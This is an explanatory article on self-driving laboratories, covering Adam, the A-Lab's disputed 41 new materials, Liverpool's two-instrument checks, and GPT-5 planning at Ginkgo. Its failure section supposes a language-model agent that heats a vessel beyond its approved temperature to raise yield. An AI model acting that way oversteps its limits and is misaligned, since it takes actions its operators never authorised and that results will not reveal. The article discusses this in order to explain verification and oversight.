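# Robots that run experiments unsupervised in laboratories, in the ocean and on Mars: reliability and oversight

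## How a robot runs an experiment and where it can go wrong

For decades, laboratory robots mostly repeated procedures that a person had written in advance. Newer systems also choose which experiment to do. They now mix chemicals and grow cells in laboratories, pick sampling sites in the ocean and select rocks to examine on Mars, often for hours or weeks with nobody watching. They work in a closed loop, which means they choose an experiment, run it, interpret the result and use that to choose the next one. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out in a closed loop.

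*Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides a self-driving laboratory into automated instruments, AI that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the work and manages the data. In chemistry, the most common method for choosing experiments in these laboratories is Bayesian optimisation, in which software fits a statistical model to the results so far and then scores the untried conditions to pick the next one. Some recent systems instead use a language-model agent, which is a large language model connected to tools or instruments that it can operate over many steps. The yeast robot Adam chose its experiments using formal logic. It is a good example of the loop because every step can be inspected.

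### Adam, a robot that studied yeast

King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) built Adam, a robot described in *The Automation of Science*, at Aberystwyth University in Wales to work on a gap in yeast genetics. Enzymes are proteins that drive the chemical reactions in a cell, and one or more genes code for each enzyme. Biologists knew that some reactions in yeast required an enzyme, but nobody had found the genes for these enzymes, which biologists call "orphan" enzymes.

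*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how the robot Adam chose its hypotheses. Its software held a logical model of yeast metabolism covering roughly 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. The software listed the enzymes that had no gene in the model, looked up the genes that make the same enzymes in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each close match became a hypothesis, for instance that the gene YER152C codes for an enzyme on the pathway by which fungi make the amino acid lysine. The software then used the model to predict that a yeast strain without that gene would grow differently when given a particular nutrient, which could be tested.

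To run the experiments, robot arms and liquid handlers took yeast strains from a freezer and placed them in plates of tiny wells. Each test compared the strain that lacked the gene with normal yeast, both with and without the nutrient. Normal yeast was needed for comparison because a nutrient that helps all yeast equally is not evidence about the gene. The software spread the repeats over the plate in a balanced pattern to make small differences easier to detect against background noise. Adam could start about a thousand experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days.

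*Measure.* Plate readers recorded the cloudiness of each well at least every half hour. Cloudiness is a proxy for the number of cells, so the readings over time form a growth curve.

To interpret the results, software smoothed the growth curves, extracted features such as growth rate and the delay before growth began, and trained a classifier to distinguish the altered strain's response to the nutrient from that of normal yeast. It then estimated how often shuffled labels would give an accuracy at least as high. The hypothesis passed if this would happen only rarely.

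*Update.* The result went back into the model of metabolism, ready for another round.

Adam put 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes through this procedure. Eighteen passed at the usual 5% threshold, and King and colleagues count 12 as confirmed hypotheses for which no earlier evidence existed. People then checked three of the genes by hand, purifying the protein each one makes and testing in a test tube whether it carried out the predicted reaction. All three did. This was an independent measurement, meaning one that checks an earlier measurement using a different physical principle or instrument. Adam had inferred the enzyme from the growth of whole cells, while the assay measured the reaction itself. One of the three genes was YER152C, which had the weakest statistics of the 18 and so benefited most from the check. For most of the 12, though, the growth curves remained the only evidence.

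The team also searched the literature and found that six of the hypotheses already had strong evidence behind them. These enzymes had seemed to be orphans only because Adam's database was incomplete. The six cases therefore had known answers against which Adam's results could be checked. Going by the probabilities that King and colleagues list, Adam's growth tests gave the right answer in five of the six.

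The machine's record of this work is unusually full. It links 6.6 million cloudiness readings to the hypotheses they bear on through a tree of more than 10,000 research units, ten levels deep, written in a logical language that other programs can query. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* gives each of the 20 genes its own file and keeps the manual studies separate from Adam's. King, Liakata and colleagues argue in *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (2011) that a robot scientist produces such a record as a by-product, since everything it does can be made explicit. A critic can trace a conclusion back to the individual wells, but the conclusion may still be wrong, as it probably was in one case described below.

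Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, again with Ross King as senior author, have carried the design further at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026), published in the Journal of the Royal Society Interface, they kept the logical search for hypotheses but had agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, design the experiments. The search produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids, and the team tested predictions about five of those. Of the nine hypotheses evaluated, including a follow-up and one judged from existing data, three came out in the predicted direction, three went the opposite way and three showed no clear effect. The follow-up was one of the successes. After a prediction about formic acid failed, the software used the data from that experiment to propose that a compound called aminoadipate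 would partly protect the cells, and it did. People still prepared stock solutions, moved some plates, carried files between machines that had no network connection, and reviewed every plan for safety before the robots ran it.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine carries out fixed steps, while autonomy means that it chooses what to do. A liquid handler that fills ten thousand wells from a script is highly automated but has almost no autonomy. A program that picks experiments for a graduate student to do by hand has high autonomy but little automation.

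Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, offer a scale with six levels.

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Every step |
| 1 | Runs single instruments | Decide the order of the steps |
| 2 | Runs a fixed pipeline across linked instruments | Schedule the work and interpret results |
| 3 | Runs experiments that users submit remotely as code | Direct the experimental strategy |
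| 4 | Proposes and runs one experiment after another | Oversee goals and safety |
| 5 | Also forms hypotheses and interprets results | Very little |

Level 3 is unusual because it changes where the scientist sits more than what the machine decides. Fox and Martens regard Level 5 as an aspiration that systems have reached only in narrow domains. Adam fits Level 5 within its area of yeast genetics, but only after people had set up the problem. According to *Rusty C3PO*, a University of Cambridge article about the project, the biologist Stephen Oliver and his postdoctoral researcher helped construct the metabolic model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth medium. King and colleagues addressed the objection that Adam's discoveries were already implicit in how they had framed the problem. They granted that the knowledge was modest but denied that it was trivial.

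A high level of autonomy does not guarantee reliability. Adam could run for a few days without help, but King and colleagues called its hardware and software "brittle" and advised keeping a technician nearby. Fox and Martens note that a well-run Level 2 system on their own scale may be worth more to its users than a fragile Level 4 prototype.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) object to rating autonomy on any single scale. They would ask separately what a system has permission to change, how long its goals and permissions last, and how directly its actions affect the world. This seems the better approach for unattended robots. Software that picks yeast strains and software that steers a vehicle under an ice shelf might both be rated Level 4, even though a bad choice wastes a plate of yeast in the first case and may lose the vehicle in the second.

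### Four kinds of failure

**A wrong measurement.** Some errors are random, and repeating the experiment averages them out. A systematic error pushes many measurements the same way, so averaging does not remove it. If a plate reader reads 5% high, a hundred repeats will give consistent results that are all 5% high. Adam's statistical methods handled noise, missing readings and a good deal of contamination, but Sparkes and colleagues concede that a person would notice a flawed plate, a faulty instrument or a plate in the wrong position more easily than the robot.

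A robot can also **misinterpret sound data**. Adam's tests indicated that the gene YIL033C codes for an enzyme called glutaminase, and the statistics were among the best for any of the 20 hypotheses. Across 11 nutrients, shuffled labels would give so good a result less than once in ten thousand tries. But YIL033C codes for part of a protein that regulates metabolism generally, which could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model did not include that kind of regulation, so its software could not take this alternative into account. More repeats would have made the conclusion look firmer without correcting this. Sparkes and colleagues leave open that the gene does both jobs. The dispute about the A-Lab, a robot laboratory whose builders claimed 41 new materials, is also largely about interpretation.

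A robot's prediction can be correct even when its data don't clearly support the reasoning behind it. The Chalmers system's software predicted that extra glutamate would make yeast more sensitive to a compound called spermine, because glutamate would build up inside the cells. The yeast did become more sensitive, but mass spectrometry showed no clear rise in glutamate inside the cells. If the system had recorded only growth, the result would have seemed to confirm the reasoning too.

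**An action that nobody authorised.** Every unattended system needs operating limits, the stated range of conditions and actions in which it has been shown to work and is allowed to act. Adam could hardly exceed its limits because its software could only combine known strains with a short list of nutrients. A language-model agent with access to instruments, files and a network has many more ways to exceed them. Suppose an agent told to improve a reaction's yield heats the vessel beyond the temperature its operators approved. This is a failure even if the yield improves, the measurement is right and no one gets hurt, and looking at the results will not reveal it. Zhu and Cai observe that an agent's correct use of a tool does not establish that it had permission to use it.

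**Physical harm or loss** includes injury, fire, ruined samples, broken instruments and lost vehicles, such as the autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs, untethered robots that carry out a mission without a pilot) that have disappeared beneath Antarctic ice. The trigger can be minor. Fox and Martens point to clogs, precipitates and contamination, which experienced technicians deal with routinely but which can make an automated platform fail. The usual defence against the dangerous cases is an interlock, a hardware or software barrier that blocks a dangerous action whatever command the planner sends.

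### Verification and oversight

Verification is a check, independent of whatever produced a plan or result, that the plan or result is right. Oversight is the ability of people, or of a separate system answerable to them, to watch, stop or correct the robot. People often conflate the two as "human in the loop", but a laboratory can have either one without the other. A technician standing beside Adam could have stopped a jammed robot arm but could not have seen that the glutaminase conclusion was doubtful. The test-tube assays could expose a wrong conclusion weeks later, but they gave no one a way to stop the robot.

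The more independent a check is, the more useful it is. In Brunnsåker and colleagues' system, one GPT-4o agent chose the best of several experimental plans and another translated it into machine-readable form. The system checked the translation against the original hypothesis. That should catch mistakes in format and content, but it is unlikely to catch a mistaken belief about yeast in the original plan, because the translation would preserve it. The mass spectrometer is a stronger check because its readings do not depend on what the language model assumed. By Zhu and Cai's definition, success is verifiable only when evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. For a whole laboratory, Fox and Martens recommend comparing the automated method with an accepted reference method, using samples that span the relevant range and enough repeats to show how much results vary within and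 between runs.

Some forms of oversight are weak. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of control. The button helps only if someone is watching, understands what is going wrong and has time to press it. The safety review at Chalmers avoids some of these problems by coming before the experiment, when a person has time to read the plan. Fox and Martens propose something similar for autonomous platforms, with human checkpoints before high-risk actions and limits on the reagents and steps the system may use.

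### How small error rates add up

An unattended run can have so many steps that even a low error rate per step makes an error somewhere in the run likely. Suppose a run has n steps, all of them necessary, and each succeeds with probability p. The probability that every step succeeds is pⁿ. With 100 steps and a 99% chance of success at each, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so about 37% of runs finish without an error.

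| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

By the same formula, for 95% of 100-step runs to be free of error, each step can fail at most about once in 2,000 attempts.

One good demonstration also proves little about reliability. If 37% of runs are clean, a team that makes five attempts has a 90% chance of getting at least one clean run and less than a 1% chance of getting five. Zhu and Cai cite a benchmark of language-model agents on service tasks in which reliability likewise dropped when agents had to succeed on every repeat rather than only occasionally.

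The formula assumes that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. This is often untrue of real equipment. Suppose errors come only from bad batches of plates, one run in a hundred gets a bad batch, and a bad batch spoils every step. The error rate per step is still 1%, but 99% of runs are now clean. When errors share a cause, the proportion of clean runs can therefore be much higher than pⁿ. Repeating a measurement is also a weaker safeguard, because a bad plate spoils all the repeats on it.

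Error recovery changes the figure more than anything else. Suppose the system notices a failed step with probability d and then retries it once, with the same chance of success, p. The success rate per step becomes p + (1 − p) × d × p. If the system notices every failure, 99% per step rises to 99.99%, and 99% of the 100-step runs end without an uncorrected error. If it notices nine failures in ten, about 90% do. If it notices half, only 60% do. When the machine-readable version of a protocol fails a check in the Chalmers software, the agent generates it again, up to three times. The Chalmers growth experiments instead use around ten repeats per condition, so the analysis can discard a well whose curve looks abnormal.

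The outcome depends on d, which is high for a dropped plate and close to zero for a misreading that looks normal. When the system detects none of its errors, the robot still completes all 100 steps and delivers a result, but 63% of those results contain at least one error. A retry also requires enough material to repeat the step. Adam could thaw the same strain and grow it again, but a robot that has used up its only sample cannot repeat the step, even if its software detects the fault immediately.

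## A robot laboratory's claim to have made 41 new materials

The A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and baking them. The materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder leads the lab, which the University of California and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory operate. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published in Nature, reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of the 58 it attempted. Chemists outside the project soon concluded that none of the 41 was new. Nature published a correction in January 2026, and the paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, claims 36 compounds out of 57.

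The critics used the A-Lab's own X-ray measurements. They praised the robotics but disputed the software's conclusions about the powders the robots had made.

### Choosing and making the compounds

People chose the targets before the robots started, with the help of a screening program. They began with the Materials Project, a public database of crystals with energies computed from quantum mechanics. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of competing compounds with the same elements in the same proportions has a lower energy. The program kept compounds that were stable or within a hundredth of an electronvolt per atom of being stable. They also had to be marked "theoretical", meaning that the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard catalogue of known crystals, had no matching entry. Further filters, including a check against a collection of published syntheses, left Szymanski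 and colleagues with 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of these would survive in air, and the team picked targets for which it could easily get the ingredients.

The software drew its recipes from 33,343 published procedures by finding known compounds that resembled the target and borrowing their ingredients. In the supplement to the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues give the example of MgNi(PO₃)₄, a phosphate of magnesium and nickel. The closest match was a phosphate of barium and magnesium, so the software kept that compound's magnesium and phosphate ingredients and replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. A separate model proposed a temperature of 900 °C. Each target received up to five such recipes.

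An automatic balance then dispensed the powders, a centrifuge mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes, and a robot arm loaded the dried mixture into one of four furnaces, which held it at full temperature for four hours. Another arm handled the cooled product, which was ground to a fine powder, spread on a holder and scanned for eight minutes in an X-ray diffractometer. Software identified the compounds in the powder and estimated how much of each was present.

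If no recipe produced the target with a yield above 50%, a program called ARROWS³ used the results to choose the next experiments, an approach known as active learning. ARROWS³ assumes that solid ingredients mostly react two at a time. It records which pairs react and what they form, then looks for ingredients that avoid intermediate products that would release little energy in turning into the target, because those reactions tend to stall.

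ARROWS³ worked well for the compound CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first recipes produced calcium phosphate and iron phosphate, which would release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom by reacting further. The program then proposed pairs of ingredients that the A-Lab had not yet tested together. One pair formed a different intermediate, which would release 77 thousandths, and at 1,000 °C this route produced a powder that was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉.

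Recipes borrowed from the literature produced 35 of the 41 claimed successes. Active learning improved the yield for nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced none of the target material. In the original count, 130 of the 355 recipes tested produced their target. The lab failed to make 17 targets, mostly because the reactions were too slow for a four-hour bake. The team later reground or reheated some of these by hand and reported two more successes, for a total of 43.

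### Reading a powder from its X-ray pattern

A crystal repeats the same arrangement of atoms over and over, so its atoms lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays that scatter off parallel layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, which follow from Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle at which the rays strike them. Each spacing in the crystal can produce a peak in the measured intensity. The peak's position gives the spacing, and its height depends on the types and positions of the atoms. The grains in a powder point in every direction, so the measurement is a single curve of intensity against angle, which loses some information about the three-dimensional structure.

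Rietveld refinement is the usual way to compare such a curve with a possible structure. The analyst supplies a candidate crystal, or several if the powder is a mixture, and a computer calculates the pattern that it should produce. The computer then adjusts features such as the size of the repeating unit, the size of the grains and the share of each compound until the calculated curve lies as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is the weighted profile residual:

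R_wp = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ,measured − yᵢ,calculated)² / Σ wᵢ(yᵢ,measured)² ]

The sum runs over all points on the curve, and the weights wᵢ give more influence to the more precise points. A perfect match would give zero.

A low R_wp means the candidate structure could have produced the data. It doesn't exclude other candidates, because different structures can give the same powder pattern and the refinement tests only the ones somebody supplied. A complicated structure also has more adjustable features, so it can match the curve better without being right.

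The mismatch figure also does not distinguish serious discrepancies from minor ones. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the main critique of the A-Lab, points out that a completely unexplained peak may raise the figure by the same amount as slightly wrong peak shapes. Wrong shapes are usually a minor problem, but an unexplained peak may mean that the sample contains another compound or that the whole model is wrong.

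The A-Lab automated this work with two programs. The first, a neural network trained on simulated patterns of known compounds and of the target, made the initial identification. It ran 100 times on each sample, each time with a random half of its connections switched off. It took the most frequent answer and reported the share of runs that gave that answer as its confidence. The second program then did the Rietveld refinement, choosing which features to adjust and when to reset them.

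The second program learned by trial and error, with a reward for lowering R_wp in few steps. Szymanski and colleagues report that they trained it on eight patterns from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃, then tested it on three mixtures of two other simple compounds, where it recovered roughly the right proportions. That is a narrow range of training and testing for software later used to assess compounds such as Na₃Ca₁₈Fe(PO₄)₁₄. The reward also favored close fits, which, as explained above, are weaker evidence than they look.

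### A predicted crystal and an old yellow pigment

Many of the disputed compounds involve compositional disorder, in which atoms of two elements randomly occupy the same set of positions in a crystal, instead of each element having its own set. In a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, the sodium and potassium atoms are scattered over the same sites, and their proportions can vary continuously.

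Standard quantum calculations need a whole atom at every position, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. A compound that chemists have known for decades in disordered form can have an ordered counterpart in the database marked as theoretical. Anyone using the database to look for new materials can mistake that counterpart for a new compound.

One of the 41 claimed materials was Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, an oxide of tin, antimony and lead. The Materials Project predicted a structure in which tin and antimony each have their own positions. Chemists had reported Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅ in 1986, with tin and antimony sharing positions at random. Doubling the second formula gives Pb₄Sn₂Sb₂O₁₃, so the two compounds have the same composition. Their atoms also occupy almost the same places, and the only real difference is how tin and antimony are distributed among those places.

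That difference barely affects how X-rays scatter, because they scatter off electrons. In this compound, tin loses four of its 50 electrons and antimony loses five of its 51, leaving both with 46. Swapping one for the other therefore hardly changes the diffraction pattern. The predicted ordering would add some peaks by making the crystal less symmetrical, but Leeman and colleagues calculated that these would be very weak.

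They then got a good fit to the A-Lab's data using the known disordered compound and a little tin oxide. The chemists who reported the compound in 1986 had also found a small tin oxide impurity in their sample. This doesn't prove that the A-Lab failed to make the ordered crystal, but the data give no reason to think it succeeded. The simpler explanation is that it made the disordered compound, a relative of Naples yellow, a pigment whose tin-bearing variants date back to ancient Egypt.

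For some other targets, the X-ray pattern could have shown whether the crystal was ordered as predicted. Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel, was one of the two compounds that people made by reheating a failed sample. The predicted ordered crystal repeats every 4.20 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). According to Bragg's law, it should produce a peak at about 21.1° with X-rays of the common wavelength 1.54 ångströms. In the disordered version, identical layers halfway between the others scatter the rays exactly out of step, which cancels the peak. The measured pattern has no peak at that angle.

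The size of the repeating unit points the same way. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the repeat distance of the mixture changes almost linearly from one end of the range to the other. Pure magnesium oxide repeats every 4.214 ångströms, pure nickel oxide every 4.1718, and the A-Lab's sample every 4.2031. The share of magnesium is therefore

(4.2031 − 4.1718) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.74,

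which is very close to the three-quarters in the recipe. This is what a random mixture of the two oxides would give, and such mixtures have been familiar to chemists for decades.

Ordering in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ would produce a telltale peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°, so they could not have detected it. A chemist who had asked beforehand how to tell the ordered and disordered versions apart could have started the scan slightly lower.

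### The case against the 41

The dispute began when Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, posted objections on X soon after the Nature paper appeared. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then offered to work with him on a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World. Their groups went through all 43 compounds and published the result in PRX Energy in March 2024.

In the A-Lab's own analysis, seven of the 43 materials made up less than half of their powder by weight. The other 36 counted as full successes, including the two obtained with human help. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four shortfalls in 35 of these 36.

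| Shortfall | Samples affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support a conclusion | 18 | KBaPrWO₆, where clear peaks remain unexplained |
| The fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, predicted as ordered but fitted as disordered |
| Nothing in the data supports the predicted ordering, and a known disordered version exists | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
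| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 | MnAgO₂, an oxide of manganese and silver |

The numbers add up to more than 36 because some samples have several problems. The critics' estimate that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds comes from the 24 cases of unsupported ordering. In 16 of those 24, they did not class the fit as very poor. Better curve fitting alone would not have been enough to support the claim, because the software could match the curve well and still identify the wrong crystal.

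Other samples had more ordinary problems. The A-Lab's fit for K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ left several peaks unexplained, all of which belong to chromium oxide, a common leftover when chemists bake chromium compounds. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, Leeman and colleagues got a much better match with four known substances, two of which were unreacted ingredients. In their fit, a known disordered compound with the target's composition made up only 21% of the powder. The A-Lab had classed this sample as more than half target.

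They trace these errors to looking only for confirmation. Suppose a chemist heats elements X, Y and Z in the hope of making XYZ. Besides showing that XYZ fits the pattern, the chemist has to check whether XY, XZ, YZ, other known combinations or the unreacted ingredients would also fit. So many inorganic compounds are already known that they can often explain the pattern, and the evidence for a new compound has to be stronger than the evidence for that explanation. If the claimed novelty is the ordering of the atoms, the evidence has to show that ordering.

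Leeman and colleagues accept that three compounds were probably made as predicted, which would be a success rate of 5% instead of 71%. They call the evidence convincing only for CaFe₂P₂O₉, which is also the closest to a discovery in the set. Mineralogists described it in 2023 as a new natural mineral, crocobelonite, and Szymanski and colleagues note that this description was published after they had submitted their own paper.

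The critique by Leeman and colleagues also has limits. They did not have the raw measurements, so they reconstructed the curves from published images, which lowers the quality of the data. They offer full alternative refinements for only some of the compounds and say that their own fits could be improved. For many of the phosphates, they show that known compounds match the main peaks, but not that these compounds explain the entire pattern. This is enough to undermine a claim of novelty, because the burden of proof lies with the people making it, but it is less useful for establishing what was in every crucible.

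### Ceder's reply and Nature's correction

Ceder conceded part of the criticism early on, saying in a response quoted by VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that "a human can perform a higher-quality [X-ray diffraction] refinement on these samples". He said the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. His group also maintained that the system could quickly prove that a substance can be made, after which human chemists could improve the synthesis and study the material. Leeman and colleagues rejected this defence, arguing that if the software misidentified the product, the experiment had not proved that the substance could be made.

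The formal correction took more than two years to appear. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They had also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers for Nature had assessed the work. The team upheld the software's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and judged the other four inconclusive. They removed the 41st compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, from the count because they had included it in the training data by mistake.

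These 36 are a different set from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. They left out samples that were less than half target material and included the two compounds that people had finished by hand, while the correction did the opposite.

Szymanski and colleagues originally wrote that, to their knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports. Their corrected supplement lists an earlier report of the same or a related composition for 44 of the 57 targets.

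| | Reported as made, including the two finished by hand | Not made |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier report of the same or a related composition | 38 | 6 |
| No earlier report found | 4 | 9 |

The A-Lab and its operators thus reported success with 86% of the targets that had some precedent and 31% of those that had none. The software had not used the earlier reports to design its first recipes, so copying alone doesn't explain the difference. Compounds that chemists have already made probably tend to form more easily. Still, the comparison suggests that the A-Lab's overall success rate would be a poor guide to how it would do with unknown materials.

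The critics dispute all four successes that had no precedent. They consider the fits for KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄ too poor to count as evidence. For CaNi(PO₃)₄, they say the X-ray pattern can't show whether calcium entered the crystal, because a known nickel phosphate gives almost the same pattern.

The copy of the corrected paper on PubMed Central, a public archive, still has a summary line crediting the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

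### What the two sides still dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues accept a disordered or partly disordered version of a target if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure. They reason that databases of computed crystals contain only ordered structures, so a laboratory testing the databases' predictions has to allow for some disorder. A powder of the lead-tin-antimony pigment would count as a success under this rule, but Leeman and colleagues would call it a failure because the database predicted an ordered crystal and the A-Lab made a known disordered one. They argue that the difference matters because disorder can change how a material conducts electricity, responds to magnets or speeds up reactions.

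The two sides can therefore agree about what is in a crucible and still report very different success rates. The corrected rule is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a compound with a given composition, but it is too lenient for a claim of discovery like the one in the 2023 paper's title.

The two sides also disagree about facts. In their reanalysis, Szymanski and colleagues checked whether any known compound other than the target could explain the peaks. They say that in all 36 cases they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. This is close to the test the critics had demanded, and it goes well beyond what the software did in 2023. But it shows only that the target is present, not that it makes up most of the powder. The corrected paper acknowledges that many samples contain prominent by-products.

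The reanalysis was also a more careful reading of the original X-ray scans, with no independent measurement. For one of the failures, CaCr₂P₂O₉, the team had also used an electron microscope with an X-ray detector. It showed that the product had 0.37 phosphorus atoms for every metal atom, instead of the 0.66 expected from the ingredients, because much of the phosphate had evaporated in the furnace. A similar measurement on the claimed successes could have tested whether, for instance, the calcium in CaNi(PO₃)₄ had ended up in the same crystals as the nickel.

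A wrong identification can also affect later experiments, because the A-Lab uses its results to choose what to try next. Its database of 88 reactions includes one in which potassium carbonate and manganese oxide form KMn₃O₆. Leeman and colleagues think this product was more likely one or more known layered compounds with a different structure. If they are right, ARROWS³ stored the error and could use it to plan later recipes. The manual reanalysis came after the experiments had finished, so it could correct the published count but not the software's earlier decisions.

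### Two instruments and a repeat at Liverpool

A team at the University of Liverpool built a stricter check into the experimental loop. In *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024), wheeled robots carried samples from an automated synthesis machine to two analytical instruments, which human chemists could still use between the robots' visits.

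One instrument was a mass spectrometer, which weighs molecules. The other measured nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), in which atomic nuclei in a strong magnetic field absorb radio waves at frequencies that depend on the atoms around them. Chemists set the pass mark for each instrument before the experiment. The robots continued with a reaction only if its product passed both tests, and they repeated promising reactions to check the results before basing further work on them.

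Suppose a reaction must pass tests on two instruments, each of which wrongly passes 10% of failed reactions and wrongly rejects 10% of successful ones. If the instruments make their mistakes independently, only 1% of failed reactions will pass both tests, but 19% of successful ones will fail at least one. Requiring both passes is often still worthwhile when a robot will spend days building on a result.

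The two instruments also have different weaknesses. A mass spectrometer may not distinguish two molecules that have the same atoms in different arrangements, because their masses are the same. NMR often can, because it responds to the arrangement. Repeating the reaction protects against errors in a single run, such as a bad dose or a contaminated vial. It would not have helped with Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, because a second batch would have given the same ambiguous pattern.

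A second instrument would have solved the A-Lab's problem only if it could detect ordering. The Liverpool robots worked with molecules, which have definite masses. The A-Lab's products are solids, often mixed with by-products that are hard to separate, and measuring the elements in such a powder gives an average over everything in it. Even a pure sample of the tin-antimony compound would have the same composition whether it was ordered or not. Leeman and colleagues suggest growing small single crystals, whose X-ray patterns keep much of the information that is lost with a powder. For some compounds they suggest neutron diffraction, which can distinguish certain elements that look alike in X-ray measurements.

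### How people supervise the A-Lab in 2026

The A-Lab still runs through the night without staff in the room. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops, and the robots can't always restart it themselves. A graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how the student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

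Such interruptions have been fairly common. Szymanski and colleagues report an average exception rate of about 3.9% over 2,455 samples and a year and a half of operation. Mechanical trouble, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, accounted for 89% of the exceptions. The affected task waits until a person intervenes, while the other stations keep working. For most problems, a prepared procedure guides the operator through the recovery. About one sample in 200 was lost to a broken crucible, and a person had to remove the remains and mark the sample as lost in the software.

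The alerts are a sensible way to oversee mechanical faults, because a stalled sample usually does little harm and can wait until a student responds. But they go out only when equipment stops, so they don't catch a misidentified powder.

Checking every identification by hand would be slow. Scientific American puts the A-Lab's pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher, and Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to do the analysis. One compromise would be to let the software handle routine results but have a chemist compare any apparently new compound with the known alternatives before the laboratory claims it. The A-Lab made its 41 claims in 17 days, or two to three a day, and one experienced crystallographer might have been able to review them as they came in.

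## Biology laboratories run by language-model agents: GPT-5 at Ginkgo and AutoDNA

The A-Lab used specialised programs to pick ingredients and read X-ray patterns. Two teams that published in 2026 instead used general-purpose language models for much of the planning in biology laboratories. At Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed tens of thousands of chemical mixtures for robots to test. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a group of language-model agents called AutoDNA planned experiments on DNA and wrote the code that operated the instruments.

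### Making protein without living cells

A cell makes protein by copying a gene into RNA, which its ribosomes translate into a chain of amino acids. Cell-free protein synthesis does this in a tube. Technicians grow bacteria, break them open and keep the liquid that comes out, called lysate, which still contains the ribosomes. They add DNA that codes for the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The method lets researchers try out new proteins quickly.

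Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, asked GPT-5 to make the process cheaper. Their test protein was a form of green fluorescent protein, whose brightness shows how much of it a sample contains. The number to minimise was the cost per gram:

cost per gram = cost of a litre of reaction mixture ÷ grams of protein from that litre

A recipe can therefore improve by costing less or by yielding more. The benchmark was a recipe from the bioengineer Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. Each litre cost $1,676 and yielded about 2.4 grams, or $698 a gram.

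### How GPT-5's designs reached the robots

GPT-5 designed one plate of 384 wells at a time. A full plate tested 78 mixtures with four repeats of each, and the remaining wells held controls and known amounts of purified protein for calibration. GPT-5 could fill 11 microlitres of each 20-microlitre reaction with ingredients from a list. The other nine microlitres held lysate, DNA and a standard buffer, in amounts that people had fixed.

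GPT-5 wrote each design as a structured file, and a program checked the file against rules that Ginkgo's staff had written with Pydantic, a Python library. The rules covered the layout of the plate, the controls, the number of repeats, the ingredients in stock and the volumes the machines could dispense. Designs that broke a rule did not go to the robots. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail.

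Other software translated the accepted designs into instructions for the laboratory. The laboratory consists of carts that each carry one instrument and a robot arm, and a track moves plates between the carts. The machines dispensed the ingredients into each plate, usually kept it at 30 °C for 20 hours and then measured its fluorescence. Software converted the readings into amounts of protein and returned them to GPT-5, which wrote notebook entries interpreting the data and designed the next batch.

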